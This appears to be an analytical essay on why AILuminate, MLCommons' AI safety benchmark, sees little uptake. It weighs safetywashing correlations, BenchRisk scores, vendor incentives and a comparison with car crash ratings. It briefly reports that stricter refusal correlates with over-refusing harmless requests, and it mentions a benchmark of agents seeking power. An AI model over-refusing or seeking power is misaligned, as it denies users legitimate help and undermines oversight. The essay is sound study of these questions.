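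A consortium benchmark probably collects enough information to score a model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied a method from human exams that estimates each test-taker's ability and how informative each question is. They analyzed the answers that up to 192 models gave to 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. Many prompts were of little use because nearly every model passed them or nearly every model failed them. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate a model's full score.

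AILuminate has 12,000 prompts, so it should be able to distinguish between most models if MLCommons publishes the percentages behind the grades. It needs far more than ten prompts, because ten can't confirm that a system gives violating responses less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers did not include AILuminate among their eight benchmarks, and an official run would not have given them the answers to individual prompts that their method requires.

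Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that a single safety score leaves out a lot, since one underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models across the eight benchmarks. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

Another weakness of an overall grade is that all hazards count equally, although users ask about some much more often than others. Yu and colleagues multiplied a model's failure rate in each category by how often such requests appear in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful ones. Because hateful requests were also more common, the estimated exposure to that failure was about six times as high rather than twice as high. (Two other estimates in the same table don't match the researchers'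 formula, but these two do.)

### Do safety scores just track capability?

Buyers would also have little reason to look at a safety score if it mostly duplicated a general ranking of models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, July 2024) investigated whether safety scores do this. The title refers to presenting an improvement in general capability as progress on safety.

They combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of models with the ranking by that score. Their main results came from 26 chat models. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and minus 100% means one is the reverse of the other.

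| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS, on everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| HarmBench requests with human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| BBQ, questions that give too little information | −37.3% |
| WMDP, biology part, where less knowledge scores as safer | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked model capability. The study didn't cover AILuminate, which came out five months later. The most similar tests it did cover were the jailbreak tests, which also score answers to harmful requests, and more capable models tended to do slightly worse on them. If the same is true of AILuminate, buyers would learn something from its grades that they couldn't learn from a capability ranking.

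Developers may be slow to report consortium benchmarks partly because a company that wants to show progress with every release would find a test like TruthfulQA more convenient. A more capable model will usually score higher on such a test without any extra work on safety.

Some of the researchers were judging their own benchmarks. Dan Hendrycks and Steven Basart, for example, also worked on ETHICS and on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether agents seek power or cause harm in text-based games. ETHICS still fared badly, with one of the highest correlations with capability, while MACHIAVELLI's correlation was negative.

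Later work supports the main finding with qualifications. In a follow-up that used different benchmarks and so was not a replication, Wang and colleagues found that the link with capability depends on how a benchmark calculates its score. R-Judge results had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, when the score gave equal weight to harmful and harmless sessions, but only 0.16 when it counted harmless sessions alone. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models, so results from small samples should be treated with caution.

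### Is AILuminate a poor test?

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* provides some evidence against the idea that developers and institutes avoid AILuminate because other tests are better. The paper lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 measures that reduce the risk. It then scores 26 benchmarks using BenchRisk, a system that rates how well a benchmark guards against misleading its users.

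Each kind of failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of up to 1, and a benchmark earns points for the risk it removes. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8. MLCommons restricts official runs of AILuminate, and under BenchRisk's scoring this cuts the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. The researchers add up the points for each of five qualities and convert the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

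| Benchmark | Average of five qualities | Longevity | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | 74 | 75 | 51 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | 61 | 52 | 44 |
| BBQ | 49 | 0 | 51 |
| MLCommons v0.5 | 41 | 21 | 48 |
| TruthfulQA | 38 | 0 | 31 |
| AIR-Bench | 34 | 4 | 43 |

Quality, at least as BenchRisk defines it, doesn't seem to decide which tests people use. AILuminate had the highest average score of the 26 benchmarks BenchRisk scored, and its average rose by 33 points between v0.5 and v1.0. Yet UK AISI lists AIR-Bench, not AILuminate, for use in its Inspect toolkit, and NVIDIA names BBQ in its model cards.

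Part of the reason is that BenchRisk gives benchmarks credit for secrecy. AILuminate gets points for limiting who can run the official test and for hiding its evaluator, but these measures also keep the full test out of public toolkits. BenchRisk's creators acknowledge that some of the measures can make a benchmark less useful to scientists. They designed BenchRisk for people who make decisions from a score, whereas researchers and developers account for much of the use of safety benchmarks so far.

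AILuminate's lead also deserves some suspicion because the BenchRisk team has ties to AILuminate. At least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate, and the same is true of v0.5 and BBQ. The makers of three benchmarks, apparently these three, entered their own scores for the BenchRisk team to confirm. MLCommons says that participants in its working group helped researchers from the UL Research Institutes build a "benchmark of benchmark reliability", which seems to be an early form of BenchRisk. Sean McGregor, BenchRisk's first author, spoke for UL at AILuminate's launch.

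*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* began its list of failures with the problems found in v0.5, so it partly graded AILuminate on faults that the benchmark's makers had already set out to fix. The paper acknowledges that building the list in this order probably favours early benchmarks in some ways and may hurt them in others.

The scores also depend heavily on judgement. When five of the authors scored BBQ separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. A difference of a few points between two benchmarks therefore means little, but AILuminate's 13-point lead over the second-placed test is harder to explain by disagreement between scorers. Somebody without links to MLCommons would need to repeat the scoring to rule out bias.

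### The pace of grading

New models now come out much more often than early versions of AILuminate did. MLCommons took eight months to go from v0.5 to v1.0. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about three months after METR evaluated its predecessor, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 19 days after Astra. A buyer who waited for MLCommons to grade a model could find that its developer had already replaced it.

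Slow revisions to the test don't have to delay grades, because MLCommons can send its existing hidden prompts to a new model on the day of release. If slow revisions were the main problem, newer models would still be graded eventually. But in January 2026, the French results covered only models from 2024, so something else must be holding back the grading.

MLCommons can also move quickly when companies want a benchmark. On 1 April, MLCommons (2026) published results for MLPerf Inference v6.0, which measures how fast systems run trained AI models. Five of the eleven datacentre tests were new or updated since the previous round six months earlier. Meta contributed engineering work on one of them, and Shopify supplied product data for another.

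A safety benchmark is harder to revise than a performance benchmark like MLPerf, because people must agree on which answers are acceptable and check the evaluator against human judgements in each language. Even so, the comparison with MLPerf suggests that AILuminate's slow pace is partly due to low demand. If more developers wanted grades, more of them would contribute staff and data.

### Why vendors compete on speed

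Many companies voluntarily submit their own MLPerf results. In the April round, 24 organisations submitted results, including AMD, Dell, Google, Intel and NVIDIA. Three of the 24 were submitting for the first time. Submissions of multi-machine systems had risen 30% in six months, and the largest system had 288 AI chips. MLCommons says this shows that technology providers want to showcase such systems. It also has rules for how companies may quote MLPerf results, which suggests that some companies use them in marketing.

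MLCommons chose all seven developers covered in AILuminate's first round. That total isn't directly comparable with the total for a hardware benchmark, because far more companies sell servers and cloud computing than develop leading language models.

NVIDIA is a better comparison because it submitted to MLPerf in April 2026 and its staff work on AILuminate. Yet one of its Nemotron models is on MLCommons' opt-out list, and distrust of MLCommons is unlikely to be the reason.

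Speed is easier to sell than safety. If a chatbot company needs 1,000 of one vendor's servers and another vendor's are 25% faster, it could manage with 800 of the faster ones, and it can work out the saving before it buys. A safer chatbot prevents harm, often to people who aren't the customer, and the company may never know that it did.

Vendors also have less to gain from publishing a safety grade than a speed result, and they risk more. A vendor can advertise any improvement in speed, but a much safer model may get the same grade as the one it replaces. If a model is graded Fair, journalists and competitors could quote that grade for as long as the model is on sale.

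Developers might also worry that a better grade would make their product worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether it answers harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations ranged from −0.67 to −0.77). This doesn't prove that making a model stricter would cause it to refuse more harmless requests, but customers are much more likely to notice an unnecessary refusal than a harmful answer that the model didn't give.

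Some evidence weighs against the incentive explanation. Anthropic published several content tests on which Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor, so developers don't publish only flattering results. But Anthropic could explain those declines itself and decide how much they mattered. It would have less control if MLCommons published a lower grade for it next to a competitor's higher one. The incentive explanation therefore fits the evidence better than explanations based on scope or pace.

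### Would official recognition help?

A developer can't currently count on an AILuminate grade to win a government contract or satisfy a regulator, and MLCommons itself has complained to financial regulators about this uncertainty.

Benchmarks don't always need official recognition to attract submitters. Twenty-four organisations took part in MLPerf's April results, although MLCommons didn't mention any regulator or purchasing rule when it announced them. MLPerf measures speed, which buyers already value.

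Recognition probably matters more for safety because buyers can't easily see the benefit themselves. If a government gave bidders extra credit for a grade of Very Good, the grade would help them win sales. Recognition is therefore a way to fix the incentive problem rather than a separate explanation. AILuminate has had so little recognition that it's hard to learn from it how much recognition would help. The history of car safety offers more evidence.

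### The comparison with crash ratings

MLCommons cites the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), versions of which are run by organisations in several parts of the world, as a precedent for AILuminate. It claims that five-star cars rose to more than 86% of a large market over several decades, but it does not name the market, the year or a source.

Figures from the Australasian program, ANCAP, come close:

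- Razagui (2012), in *Market Insight*, gives a five-star share of 14% for 2000 to 2004, 40% for 2008 and almost three-quarters for 2011.
- Clarke, Paine and colleagues, in *Improving Vehicle Safety in Australia and New Zealand*, put it at 82% of new cars sold in Australia in 2014.
- CarAdvice's *ANCAP highlights costs and accomplishments of 2015-2016 tests* reports 87% for Australia and New Zealand together.

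These figures don't quite match the claim. Clarke and colleagues call the Australian market relatively small, and the rise took about 15 years from the first five-star rating in 2001. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published a figure of exactly 86%, but that is the share of the new vehicle fleet represented by the models on its 2023 testing list, and it does not measure how many of those models earned five stars. The 86% is therefore plausible for some market, but its source remains unclear.

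The Australian figures do support the point that ratings and a market can change together. Clarke and colleagues, most of whom worked for ANCAP, describe how this happened. ANCAP began in 1992 and took most of a decade to establish itself as accurate and independent. In 2008 an Australian-built car earned five stars for the first time, and its maker advertised the result during the Olympic Games. Other manufacturers followed, and most now ask ANCAP for a rating before launching a car. Governments and large companies also adopted policies of buying five-star cars for their fleets.

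This history weakens the idea that coarse grades discourage adoption. By 2014 more than four in five new cars in Australia had the top rating, yet manufacturers wanted it, partly because fleet buyers wouldn't accept less. A grade can be useful as a minimum standard even if it doesn't identify the best product. In one round, Euro NCAP, the European program, gave five stars to 18 of 23 cars and pointed buyers to percentage scores in four categories to compare those cars. MLCommons could publish AILuminate percentages for the same purpose.

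ANCAP's history also suggests that AILuminate's uptake may be low because the benchmark is new. AILuminate v1.0 was less than two years old in October 2026, and ANCAP had not awarded any five-star ratings at that age. But AI developers replace their products much faster than carmakers do, so a benchmark that took 16 years to appear in a major advertising campaign would miss many generations of models.

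AILuminate shares only some of the conditions that helped crash ratings:

| Condition | Crash ratings | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Public backing | A federal agency runs the US program, and several governments back Euro NCAP | A foundation owned by a Singapore government agency helps with development |
| Published ratings | Cover most new cars sold in Australia and New Zealand | Few named systems, mostly from 2024 |
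| Legal minimum | US cars must meet federal safety requirements before any rating | The EU requires evaluations of the most advanced models but sets no maximum rate of harmful answers |
| Large buyers | Governments and companies have five-star policies for their fleets | US purchasing memoranda name no benchmark |

Crash testing still takes industry money despite its public backing. CarAdvice reports that vehicle brands spent $2.22 million on the 2015–16 tests and that an average ANCAP rating cost $336,100. An AILuminate run doesn't destroy anything, so it should be far cheaper. Public money would help AILuminate most by making it less dependent on the companies it grades.

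Coverage is a bigger difference between car safety ratings and AI benchmarks. In a later year, 96% of new vehicles sold in Australia and New Zealand had a rating, according to National Collision Repairer's *ANCAP*. An unrated car stands out, and buyers may wonder why it has no rating. Most AI models have not been graded. A crash tester can also buy a car and test it, whereas an AI provider can ban benchmarking in its terms of service.

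Car buyers in the US also see crash ratings when they shop, because the ratings appear on the window stickers of new cars, according to Automotive Fleet. A company choosing an AI model would have to visit the MLCommons site to find an AILuminate grade, unless the developer had put the grade in the model card.

Legal minimum standards had mixed effects on the uptake of car safety ratings. NHTSA's statement about its top rating describes the stars as information about protection beyond what federal law requires, so US buyers already have a guaranteed minimum when they compare cars. But Clarke and colleagues recall that many Australians once assumed that any government-approved car was safe, which made it harder to interest them in ratings. Ratings can also promote safety features before the law requires them. *ANCAP reduces road trauma and death*, a summary of research on the years 2002 to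 2014, reports that Australian rules for several safety features came at least five years after ANCAP promoted those features or didn't exist at all. AILuminate therefore doesn't require a legal limit on harmful answers to be in place first.

Car safety can also be measured by counting deaths. Clarke and colleagues report that Australian road deaths fell by 29% over a decade, and that older cars accounted for a larger share of deaths than of the fleet. Better roads and policing may have contributed, and people may drive old cars differently, but researchers can check whether cars with more stars protect people better in real crashes. For chatbots, Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. A government copying the five-star fleet policies would have to choose a minimum AILuminate grade without knowing how many incidents it would prevent.
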